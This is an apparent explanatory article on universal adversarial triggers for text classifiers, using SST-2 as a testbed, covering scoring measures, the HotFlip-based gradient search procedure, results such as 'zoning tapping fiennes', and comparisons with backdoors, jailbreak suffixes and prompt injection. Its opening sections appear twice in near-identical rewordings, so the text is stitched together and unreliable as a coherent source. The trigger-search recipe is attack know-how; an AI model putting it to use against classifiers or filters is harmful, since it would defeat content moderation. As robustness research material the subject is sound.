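# Universal Adversarial Triggers and SST-2 as a Test of Language Model Robustness

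## What universal triggers are and what SST-2 contains

A universal adversarial trigger is a short, fixed string of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) that pushes a language model toward a chosen wrong output when added to any input. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example, an attack on a classifier that sorts sentences from movie reviews into positive and negative. The classifier correctly marked a sentence calling a film "visually imaginative, thematically instructive and thoroughly delightful" as positive, but marked the same sentence as negative with "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of it. Adding these three words to positive sentences reduced the share that the classifier got right from 86.2% to 29.1%.

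Those sentences come from SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Researchers use SST-2 as a testbed, meaning a fixed task, data set and scoring rule for comparing attacks and defences. It is small and familiar, and experiments on it take little compute. People disagree about whether results on it reveal much about people who attack real systems, and part of that disagreement depends on exactly what the attack is and what the data set contains.

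### Attacks and how to score them

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model make a mistake. How serious it is depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the case above, the attacker wants positive reviews to be labeled negative, knows the classifier's inner workings while searching for the string, and can add words before a review but cannot change the review.

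An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if the input changed slightly. An attacker with black-box access has neither and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs.

A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular output, while an untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong output. For a single review with two possible labels, the two are equivalent because only one label is wrong. They differ for a universal trigger, because a string that pushes every prediction toward "negative" doesn't cause errors on reviews that are already negative. Wallace and colleagues therefore needed another string to flip negative reviews to positive, and found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

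For the same reason, researchers tend to score a trigger only on the class it should flip, as Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) do in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. The same attack looks much milder when scored on both classes. If "zoning tapping fiennes" left accuracy on negative reviews unchanged, overall accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of both classes would be about 58%, compared with 29.1% on positive reviews alone.

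Two measures appear throughout this literature. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack achieves its goal, and researchers usually calculate it only over inputs the model classified correctly before the attack.

Low accuracy under attack can come from a strong attack or from a model that was already inaccurate. A model might classify 90 of 100 positive reviews correctly, then only 30 once an attacker adds a trigger, all of them from the original 90. Its accuracy under attack is 30%, and the attack success rate is 67% because the trigger flipped 60 of the 90 reviews. A poorer model might start with 50 correct and also end with 30. Its accuracy under attack is again 30%, but the attack success rate is only 40% because the trigger flipped 20 of the 50 reviews. Based on the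 published figures, "zoning tapping fiennes" has a success rate of at least 66% on positive reviews.

### What "universal" adds

An attack on a single input starts from one text $t$ and a target label $\tilde{y}$. The attacker looks for extra tokens $t_{adv}$ such that the model $f$, given the extra tokens followed by the text, outputs the target: $f(t_{adv}; t) = \tilde{y}$. The universal version asks for one string that serves a whole collection of texts $\mathcal{T}$:

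$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is small when the model gives the target label a high probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts. The best trigger is the string with the lowest average loss, and an attacker with access to the model's gradients can search for it efficiently.

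A trigger is "universal" because the same string is added to every input. It can succeed on average without working every time, and even "zoning tapping fiennes" leaves more than a quarter of positive reviews correctly classified.

Universal triggers mostly make attacks more convenient, in a way that matters for security. The attacker has to run the computationally heavy search only once. After that, anyone can copy the string from a web page and paste it in front of a text, without access to the model or any understanding of how the string works. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a sentence that someone attaches to a fake news article so that an automatic filter accepts the article as legitimate. If a trigger also transfers, meaning that it succeeds on a model for which nobody optimised it, the attacker can run the search on their own substitute model without access to the target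 model's weights.

Universal triggers also help in analyzing models. An attack on one review may exploit a quirk of that review, but a string that works on hundreds of unrelated reviews must exploit something the model does generally, which gives a clue to what the model learned from its training data.

The idea of universal triggers came from computer vision. In 2017 Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described universal adversarial perturbations, in which a single faint pattern of pixel changes makes an image classifier err on most photographs it is added to. Wallace and colleagues present triggers as the equivalent for text, but readers can see added words, whereas pixel changes can be too small to see. A text attack therefore has to be checked to make sure it is label-preserving, meaning that a human reader would still give the original label. "Amazing" in front of a hostile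 review might sway a person too, so Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their search on SST-2.

### Attacks that resemble triggers

Several other attacks go by similar names or use similar strings, and evidence about one of them does not automatically apply to the rest.

The oldest related type of attack is built for a single input. CLARE, a 2021 method described by Arockiaraj and colleagues, masks words in a given sentence and has a language model fill the gaps with fluent alternatives that lower the classifier's confidence in the right label. The resulting changes can't be reused on other sentences. Rewriting rules fall between these attacks and universal triggers. For example, one rule from a 2018 set replaces "what" before a noun with "which". The rule applies to many inputs, but only those that contain the pattern, whereas a trigger can be added to the front of any input.

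Universal triggers are very different from backdoor triggers. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training, for instance by adding doctored examples to the data, so that the model learns to respond to a secret string. "Zoning tapping fiennes" instead exploits what the sentiment classifier learned from ordinary training on ordinary reviews, so a search of the training data for planted examples would find nothing.

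The suffixes that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests are the closest in technique to universal triggers. Attackers can find them with a similar search over tokens, and some are universal in the same sense, since one suffix may work for many requests. But a suffix has to overcome the chatbot's training to refuse, and there is no correct label for the reply, so someone has to judge whether it is harmful. Wallace and colleagues found an intermediate case, a six-token string that makes GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, write racist text, though GPT-2 had no training to refuse. Of 100 samples, 63% contained an explicitly racist statement.

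In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of the user's. An injection usually works through its meaning, so a person who found it would understand what it asks for, whereas a trigger can work even if it is meaningless. Both may still be delivered the same way, since Wallace and colleagues also imagine an attacker who edits a web page so that a question-answering system gives a vile answer.

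### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) wrote *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* to study how the sentiment of a sentence depends on the sentiment of its parts, not to study attacks. A classifier that ignores word order can do well on a long review, where a few words like "awesome" are enough to show the sentiment. It does much worse on a single sentence whose sentiment depends on a "not" or a "but". To train a better classifier, Socher and colleagues needed labels for the parts of a sentence as well as for the whole.

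They began with 10,662 excerpts from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, which Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had collected for a 2005 study. They dropped 57 excerpts in foreign languages and ran the rest through a parser, a program that divides a sentence into a tree of nested phrases. A treebank is a collection of sentences with their trees. Some excerpts held more than one sentence, so the parser returned 11,855 sentences, containing 215,154 distinct phrases.

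Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, then rated every phrase, with three workers per phrase. According to the supplement by Socher and colleagues, each task showed a worker ten phrases in random order and without context, such as "its utter sincerity" or "No worse". Each phrase had a slider below it with 25 steps from "very negative" to "very positive", starting at neutral. Most workers left the slider at one of a few marked positions and rarely went to the extremes, so Socher and colleagues sorted the ratings into five classes: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. The boundaries between the classes are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

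These labels record the sentiment a reader takes from the words alone. Pang and Lee had used the reviewer's overall verdict on the film, which can conflict with the wording of an excerpt. An excerpt that opens with "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying" counted as positive in the older data because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. The reader's view is more useful for work on robustness, because whether an added string has changed the correct answer also depends on how a reader would understand the text.

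The network that Socher and colleagues proposed classified test sentences as positive or negative with 79.8% accuracy when trained only on whole sentences, and with 85.4% accuracy when trained on all the labeled phrases.

### SST-2 and its place in GLUE

The "2" in SST-2 is the number of classes. The two-class version drops the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, and merges the two grades of praise into one class and the two grades of criticism into the other. This reduces the original split of 8,544 training, 1,101 development and 2,210 test sentences to 6,920, 872 and 1,821. Researchers fit a model on the training set, choose settings with the development set, and keep the test set for the final score.

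Most people know SST-2 in the form used in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a collection of nine English tasks built from existing data sets, with a public leaderboard that ranks models by their average score. SST-2 is one of its two single-sentence tasks and is scored by accuracy.

The GLUE version has the same 872 development and 1,821 test sentences, but the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 67,349 training examples. Most of these must be phrases, since the whole treebank has only 11,855 sentences, so Wang and colleagues' description of the labels as sentence-level cannot be right for the training set. A model trained on this version has therefore seen many fragments about as long as a trigger. Another version, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, has 76,961 labels with phrases included,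 and its description includes a warning against comparing results with those on GLUE. The models in two papers that both report "SST-2" results may have been trained on quite different material.

Two other data sets are often used alongside SST-2. SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, consists of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, pairs questions with paragraphs from Wikipedia. The model must pick out the words in the paragraph that answer the question.

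### How well models score without an attack

Language models have little room left to improve on clean SST-2 sentences. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated human performance by giving crowd workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, then taking the majority vote of five workers on each of 500 test sentences. The vote matched the official label 97.8% of the time, while BERT-large, a widely used Google model, reached 94.9%. On the sentences where all five workers agreed, people scored 100% and BERT 97.5%, so some of BERT's remaining errors are on sentences that people also find unclear. The task also needs little training data, since BERT still reached 88.1% with only 500 examples.

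Later models in the same family have closed most of the gap. *NeoBERT* (2025) and *ModernELECTRA* (2026) report or collect SST-2 scores for encoders, which are compact models that turn text into numbers for a classifier rather than generate text.

| Model | Accuracy on SST-2 | Measured on | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive network from 2013 | 85.4% | test set | Socher and colleagues |
| Classifier that "zoning tapping fiennes" fools | 86.4% | test set | Wallace and colleagues |
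| EdgeCoder-31M (31 million parameters) | 92.2% | development set | *ModernELECTRA* |
| BERT-large | 94.9% | test set | Nangia and Bowman |
| ModernBERT-base | 96.0% | development set | *ModernELECTRA* |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 96.9% | development set | *NeoBERT* |
| ModernBERT-large | 97.1% | development set | *NeoBERT* |
| Majority of five crowd workers | 97.8% | 500 test sentences | Nangia and Bowman |

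*NeoBERT* notes that models passed the human average on GLUE as a whole some years ago. On SST-2 alone, the best score in the table is still slightly below the human estimate, though I would not read much into such a small gap.

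## What universal triggers are and what SST-2 contains

A universal adversarial trigger is a short, fixed string of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) that pushes a language model toward a chosen wrong output when added to any input. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, "zoning tapping fiennes", used against a classifier that sorts sentences from movie reviews into positive and negative. The classifier correctly marked a sentence calling a film "visually imaginative, thematically instructive and thoroughly delightful" as positive, but marked it as negative when the trigger came first. Adding the trigger to positive sentences reduced the share that the classifier got right from 86.2% to 29.1%.

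Those sentences come from SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of movie-review text with sentiment labels. Researchers use SST-2 as a testbed, meaning a fixed task, data set and scoring rule for comparing attacks and defences. It is small and familiar, and running experiments on it takes little compute. People disagree about whether the results reveal much about people who attack real systems, and the answer depends partly on exactly what the attack is and what the data set contains.

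### Attacks and how to score them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. How concerning it is depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the case above, the attacker wants the classifier to label positive reviews as negative, knows its inner workings while searching for the string, and can add words before a review but cannot change the review itself.

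An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if the input changed slightly. An attacker with black-box access has neither and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs.

A targeted attack is meant to produce a particular output, while an untargeted attack is meant to produce any error. For a single review with two possible labels, these attacks are the same because only one label is wrong. They differ for a universal trigger, because a string that pushes predictions toward "negative" doesn't cause errors on reviews that are already negative. Wallace and colleagues therefore needed another string for negative reviews, and found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%.

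For the same reason, researchers tend to score a trigger only on the class it should flip, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does. Scoring both classes can make the same attack look much milder. If "zoning tapping fiennes" left accuracy on negative reviews unchanged, overall accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of both classes would be about 58%, compared with 29.1% on positive reviews alone.

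Two measures appear throughout this literature. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack achieves its goal, usually calculated only over inputs that the model classified correctly beforehand.

Low accuracy under attack can result from a strong attack or from a model that was inaccurate to begin with. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that the trigger flips. A model might classify 90 of 100 positive reviews correctly without the trigger and only 30 with it, all from the original 90. Its accuracy under attack is 30%, and the attack success rate is 67%, because the trigger flipped 60 of 90 reviews. A poorer model might start with 50 correct and also end with 30. Its accuracy under attack is again 30%, but the success rate is only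 40%, because the trigger flipped 20 of 50 reviews. The published figures for "zoning tapping fiennes" imply a success rate of at least 66% on positive reviews.

### What "universal" adds

An attack on a single input starts from one text $t$ and a target label $\tilde{y}$. The attacker looks for extra tokens $t_{adv}$ such that the model $f$, given the extra tokens followed by the text, outputs the target: $f(t_{adv}; t) = \tilde{y}$. The universal version asks for one string that serves a whole collection of texts $\mathcal{T}$:

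$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is small when the model gives the target label a high probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts. The best trigger is the string with the lowest average loss, and an attacker who can compute the model's gradients can search for it efficiently.

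"Universal" means that an attacker adds the same string to every input. The trigger's effect is averaged over those inputs, so it doesn't have to work on each one. The classifier still gets more than a quarter of positive reviews right when "zoning tapping fiennes" is placed in front of them.

Searching for a trigger takes a lot of computation, but the attacker only has to do it once. After that, nobody needs access to the model to use the trigger, and anyone can copy it from a web page and paste it in front of a text without understanding how it works. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a sentence that someone adds to a fake news article so that an automatic filter accepts the article as legitimate. If a trigger also transfers, meaning that it works on a model it wasn't optimised for, the attacker can run the search on a substitute model they built and never see the target model's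 weights.

Universal triggers also give clues to what a model learned from its training data. A trigger that works on hundreds of unrelated reviews must exploit a general pattern in the model's behavior, rather than a quirk of one review, as an attack on a single review might.

The idea came from computer vision. In 2017 Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described universal adversarial perturbations, each a single faint pattern of pixel changes that makes an image classifier err when added to most photographs. Wallace and colleagues present triggers as the equivalent for text, but added words are always visible, whereas pixel changes can be too small to see and leave a dog still looking like a dog. A text trigger therefore has to be checked for whether it is label-preserving, meaning that a human reader would still give the original label. "Amazing" in front of a hostile review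 might sway a person too, so Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their search on SST-2 to avoid such triggers.

### Attacks that resemble triggers

Several other attacks go by similar names or use similar strings, and evidence about one of them does not automatically apply to the rest.

The simplest related attack targets a single input. CLARE, a 2021 method described by Arockiaraj and colleagues, masks words in a sentence and has a language model fill the gaps with fluent alternatives that lower the classifier's confidence in the right label. The resulting changes are specific to that sentence and can't be reused on others. Rewriting rules, such as the set Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, fall between single-input attacks and universal triggers. One of these rules replaces "what" before a noun with "which". It applies to many inputs, but only those that contain the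 pattern, whereas a trigger can be added to the front of any input.

Universal triggers differ from backdoor triggers, which an attacker creates by tampering with training, for instance by adding doctored examples to the data so that the model learns to respond to a secret string. "Zoning tapping fiennes" exploits what the sentiment classifier learned from ordinary training on reviews, with no planted examples in the data.

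The attacks most similar in technique are suffixes that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Attackers can find these suffixes by a similar search over tokens, and one suffix may work for many requests, so some are universal too. But a suffix has to overcome the chatbot's training to refuse, and the reply has no correct label to check it against, so someone has to judge whether it is harmful. Wallace and colleagues found something between the two, a six-token string that makes GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, write racist text. Of 100 samples, 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. Unlike these chatbots, however, GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse.

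In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of the user's. An injection usually works through its meaning, which a person reading it would understand, but a trigger can work even when it is meaningless. Triggers may still be delivered the same way. Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who edits a web page so that a question-answering system gives a vile answer.

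### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) studied how the sentiment of a sentence depends on the sentiment of its parts, without adversarial attacks in mind. A classifier that ignores word order can do well on a long review, where a few words like "awesome" are enough to determine the sentiment. It does much worse on a single sentence whose sentiment depends on a "not" or a "but". To train a better classifier, they needed labels for the parts of a sentence as well as for the whole.

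They began with 10,662 excerpts from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, which Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had collected for a 2005 study. They dropped 57 excerpts in foreign languages and ran the rest through a parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested phrases. A treebank is a collection of sentences with their parse trees. Some excerpts held more than one sentence, so the parser returned 11,855 sentences, which contained 215,154 distinct phrases.

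Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, then rated every phrase, with three workers per phrase. According to a supplement by Socher and colleagues, each task showed a worker ten randomly chosen phrases without context, such as "its utter sincerity" or "No worse". Each phrase had a slider with 25 steps from "very negative" to "very positive", which started at neutral. Most workers left the slider at one of five marked positions and rarely went to the extremes, so Socher and colleagues sorted the ratings into five classes: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. The boundaries between the classes are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

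These labels record the sentiment a reader takes from the words alone. Pang and Lee had used the reviewer's overall verdict on the film, which can conflict with an excerpt's wording. One that opens with "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying" counted as positive in the older data because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. The reader's view is more useful for work on robustness, because whether an added string has changed the correct answer also depends on how a reader would understand the text.

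The network that Socher and colleagues proposed correctly classified 79.8% of test sentences as positive or negative when trained only on whole sentences, and 85.4% when trained on all the labeled phrases.

### SST-2 and its place in GLUE

The "2" in SST-2 means there are two classes, positive and negative. This version leaves out the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, and merges the two grades of praise into one class and the two grades of criticism into the other. This reduces the training set from 8,544 sentences to 6,920, the development set from 1,101 to 872, and the test set from 2,210 to 1,821. Researchers fit a model on the training set, use the development set to choose settings, and keep the test set for the final score.

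Most people know SST-2 as part of *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a collection of nine English tasks built on data sets that the field already used. Its public leaderboard ranks models by their average score. SST-2 is one of GLUE's two single-sentence tasks and is scored by accuracy.

The GLUE version has the same number of development and test sentences, but the data catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 67,349 training examples. Wang and colleagues describe the labels as sentence-level. That cannot be right for the training set, because the whole treebank has only 11,855 sentences, so most of the training examples must be phrases. A model trained on this version has therefore probably seen many fragments about as long as a trigger. Another version, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, has 76,961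 labels for the two-class task, including phrases, and comes with a note that scores on it are not comparable with those on GLUE. Two papers that both report "SST-2" may have trained their models on quite different data.

Two other data sets often appear alongside SST-2. SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, consists of sentence pairs, and the model must classify each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, pairs questions with paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the model must pick out the words that answer the question.

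### How well models score without an attack

Models have little room left to improve on clean SST-2 sentences. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, estimated human performance by giving crowd workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, then taking the majority vote of five workers on each of 500 test sentences. The vote matched the official label 97.8% of the time, while Google's BERT-large reached 94.9%. On the sentences where all five workers agreed, people scored 100% and BERT 97.5%, so some of the remaining errors are on sentences that people also find unclear. The task doesn't need much training data either, since BERT still reached 88.1% with only 500 examples.

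Later models of the same family have closed most of the gap. *NeoBERT* (2025) and *ModernELECTRA* (2026) report SST-2 scores for a range of encoders, compact models that turn text into numbers for a classifier and do not generate text.

| Model | Accuracy on SST-2 | Measured on | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive network from 2013 | 85.4% | test set | Socher and colleagues |
| Classifier that "zoning tapping fiennes" fools | 86.4% | test set | Wallace and colleagues |
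| EdgeCoder-31M (31 million parameters) | 92.2% | development set | *ModernELECTRA* |
| BERT-large | 94.9% | test set | Nangia and Bowman |
| ModernBERT-base | 96.0% | development set | *ModernELECTRA* |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 96.9% | development set | *NeoBERT* |
| ModernBERT-large | 97.1% | development set | *NeoBERT* |
| Majority of five crowd workers | 97.8% | 500 test sentences | Nangia and Bowman |

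*NeoBERT* notes that models passed the human average on GLUE as a whole long ago. On SST-2 alone, the best score in the table is still slightly below the human estimate, but differences this small mean little. The gap between 96.0% and 97.1% on the development set is about ten sentences. A trigger that lowers accuracy by 57 points has an effect far larger than this noise.

Large general-purpose models do not necessarily outperform these small specialized ones. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) prompted a GPT model and a Gemini model to label SST-2 sentences, and their accuracies fell between 85% and 95%. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved the Gemini model's accuracy across that whole range.

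The classifier that Wallace and colleagues attacked with "zoning tapping fiennes" is near the bottom of the table. It was barely more accurate than the network from 2013, and BERT-large already scored more than eight points higher in the year the attack appeared.

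## How a trigger is found

Wallace and colleagues found "zoning tapping fiennes" with an automatic search that used the classifier's gradients and the positive reviews in the SST-2 development set. The search starts with a harmless string and replaces its words, a few at a time, with words that make a "negative" prediction more likely. Most later methods for finding triggers on SST-2 either reuse this search or were designed to fix its main weakness, which is that it produces gibberish.

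### The objective

For a classifier, the loss in the previous section's objective is the cross-entropy loss, so the attacker looks for

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ -\log p(\tilde{y} \mid t_{adv}; t) \right]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label $\tilde{y}$, in this case "negative". The other symbols are defined as before.

If the classifier gives a positive review a 5% chance of being negative, the loss is 3.00. A trigger that raises the probability to 50% lowers the loss to 0.69, and one that raises it to 95% lowers the loss to 0.05. Most of the improvement therefore comes from raising the probability to the point where the review flips. The attacker wants to flip as many reviews as possible, but the number of flipped reviews changes only when a probability crosses 50%, so it has no useful gradient. The loss changes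 smoothly, so the search can follow its gradient instead.

Averaging over every possible review is impossible, so the search uses batches from the development set. Wallace and colleagues then measured accuracy on the test set, which the search never used. Overfitting seems to be a small problem. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) later reported that a three-word trigger left accuracy at 21.3% on the development reviews used to find it and 20.0% on the test reviews.

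### Why words make the search difficult

An attacker can try to fool an image classifier by making each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever raises the error. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so an attacker can only replace "the" with another word, such as "zoning". Trying every combination is not realistic either. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives a vocabulary of 17,356 words for its SST-2 models, which allows about five trillion three-word triggers.

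A neural network first looks up an embedding for each word, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, and everything after that is ordinary arithmetic. So although the gradient with respect to a word is undefined, the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to its embedding, which shows which way to move the embedding to lower the loss. Almost every point in the embedding space belongs to no word, so the attacker still has to use that direction to choose an actual word.

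Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, working in parallel with Wallace and colleagues, used the most direct method in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. They moved the trigger's embedding along the gradient, replaced the result with the nearest real word, and repeated. On a news classifier with four topics, putting the single word "abandonware" in front of every article cut accuracy from 93% to 50%. The most common wrong answer was science and technology.

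### The estimate taken from HotFlip

Wallace and colleagues instead built on *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a method for attacking single texts. HotFlip was mainly an attack on classifiers that read text character by character. It changes a few letters to make the classifier mislabel the text. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made a classifier label an article about a South African township as science and technology instead of world news.

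A simple attacker would try every possible letter in every position and run the classifier each time. Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced these trials with an estimate. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. Flipping $a$ to $b$ then means subtracting 1 in one place and adding 1 in another, and the estimated change in the loss $J$ is the difference between two entries of the gradient:

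$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the classifier give all these entries, so the attacker needs only one gradient computation to rank every possible flip.

The same idea carries over to words. If $e$ is the embedding of the current word, $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement and $\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$ the gradient of the loss at the current word, then a first-order Taylor approximation gives

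$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$$

The last term is the estimated change, and the best replacement is the word that makes it most negative. Unlike the method of Behjati and colleagues, this rule scores only real words, so it never produces a point between words that has to be converted back into a word.

Wallace and colleagues changed HotFlip in two ways. Their search lowers the loss on a chosen wrong label, averaged over many texts, whereas HotFlip raises the loss on the correct label of one text. Their search also puts a trigger in front of the text instead of editing the text itself, so it can choose from nearly the whole vocabulary. HotFlip has less choice when it swaps whole words, because replacing "good" with "bad" changes what a review says. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tried word swaps on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, they therefore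 allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. They found 41 successful examples, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right.

### The search in order

For a three-word trigger that should turn positive reviews negative, the procedure is as follows.

1. Start with "the the the".
2. Put the current trigger in front of each review in a batch of positive reviews and run the classifier. Compute the gradient of the loss for "negative" at each of the three trigger words, and average it over the batch.
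3. For each position, score every word in the vocabulary with $(e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$ and keep the $k$ words with the lowest scores. Wallace and colleagues used $k = 20$ on SST-2.
4. Go through the positions from left to right. At each one, put in the candidates one after another, run the classifier on the batch, and keep the word that gives the lowest actual loss.
5. Repeat from step 2 with another batch until the trigger settles.

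Step 3 takes little computation because, as Li and colleagues point out, one matrix multiplication scores the whole vocabulary at every position. They also leave out the current embedding $e$, since it shifts all the scores at a position by the same amount and can't change their order. Step 4 takes most of the computation. With three positions and 20 candidates for each, it requires 60 runs over the batch, compared with about 52,000 to test every single-word swap in a vocabulary of 17,356. Song and colleagues used a related but more elaborate search to attack an SST-2 classifier, and it took about two minutes per trigger on one graphics processor.

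Step 2 averages over reviews because the trigger has to work on all of them, but averaging also makes the gradient more reliable. Li and colleagues note that a gradient from a single text can be misleading, because a network's output may change abruptly with a tiny change in its input. To test this, they ran the search with one positive review instead of a batch, and steadied the gradient by averaging over ten slightly altered copies of the review's embeddings. On one SST-2 network, the resulting trigger succeeded on 53% of reviews, the same rate as the trigger from the full batch search. On a network of a different type, copies altered with random noise produced a trigger that never succeeded, while copies shrunk by different amounts produced one that succeeded 100% of the time. Averaging over real reviews is safer when the attacker has them.

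### One step with invented numbers

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two to show how one word is replaced. The current word has the embedding $(0, 0)$, the average gradient there is $(-1, 0.5)$, and the current loss is 2.00. The loss should fall if the first coordinate goes up or the second goes down. The vocabulary has four other words.

| Word | Embedding | Score | Estimated loss |
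|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.70 | 1.30 |
| B | (0.3, −0.9) | −0.3 − 0.45 = −0.75 | 1.25 |
| C | (−0.5, 0.4) | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70 | 2.70 |
| D | (1, 1) | −1 + 0.5 = −0.50 | 1.50 |

C moves the wrong way on both coordinates. D moves furthest on the first coordinate, but its move on the second cancels half of the benefit. With $k = 2$, the search keeps B and A and runs the classifier with each of them in the trigger. If the actual losses are 1.42 for A and 1.81 for B, the search picks A, although B had the better score.

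Such reversals are expected. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current word, and a slope predicts well only over short distances. A replacement word may be far away, and the loss can flatten out or turn upward along the way. The score also grows with distance, so a word with a very large embedding can rank high even though its estimate is among the least reliable. In the example, A and B differed by only 0.05, so a small error was enough to put them in the wrong order.

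The search also runs the classifier again because replacing the first word makes the gradient estimates for the second and third out of date. It computes all three gradients with the old words in place, but the effect of a word depends on its neighbours. A forward pass measures the effect of the trigger with its current words.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) reused the search for another purpose, but re-tested the candidates on a different batch from the one used to compute the gradient. A word that looked good only because of a few unusual reviews in the first batch is then less likely to be chosen.

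The example also shows that moving to the nearest word works only if the attacker chooses a large enough step. A step of 0.1 against the gradient leads from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.1, -0.05)$, where the current word is still the closest, so nothing changes. A step of 0.5 leads to $(0.5, -0.25)$, where A is the closest word, so the search moves to A. Wallace and colleagues also tried this approach and found that it converged more slowly than the linear estimate. When Arockiaraj and colleagues compared the two on positive reviews, accuracy was 68.0% after a nearest-word search with small steps and 8.6% after a search with the linear estimate.

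### Settings that matter

Wallace and colleagues report that testing more candidates "greatly improves results". This fits the example, since with $k = 1$ the search would have had to choose B.

A beam search with a beam of one keeps only the best trigger at each position. With a beam of five, it keeps the five best partial triggers, extends each with the 20 candidates for the next position, and cuts the resulting 100 back to five. The larger beam is useful when a word helps only in combination with a later one. It brought little or no gain on classifiers, and the word-level SST-2 attack used a beam of one. It helped a good deal on question answering, where the trigger has to make the model select one particular phrase.

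The starting string hardly matters. Wallace and colleagues also started from the word closest to the centre of all the embeddings, and from several random strings, and reached similar losses each time. They conclude that many effective triggers exist, so a filter that blocks only "zoning tapping fiennes" would miss the others.

### Results on SST-2

The main target was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. It used pretrained word2vec embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, and classified 86.4% of unmodified test sentences correctly. The second target had the same design but used ELMo embeddings, which give a word different vectors in different sentences, and reached 89.6%.

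| Target | Trigger | Reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec model | zoning tapping fiennes | positive | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| word2vec model | comedy comedy blutarsky | negative | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| ELMo model | u^{b | positive | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| ELMo model | m&s~ | negative | 90.1% | 52.2% |

Longer triggers lower accuracy further, with diminishing returns. On positive reviews, one word lowered accuracy to 46%, three words to 29.1%, and ten words to 13%. The first word accounts for 40 points of the drop, the next two for 17, and the last seven for 16. Longer triggers are also easier to notice. An SST-2 sentence averages about 17 words, so a ten-word trigger makes up more than a third of the combined text.

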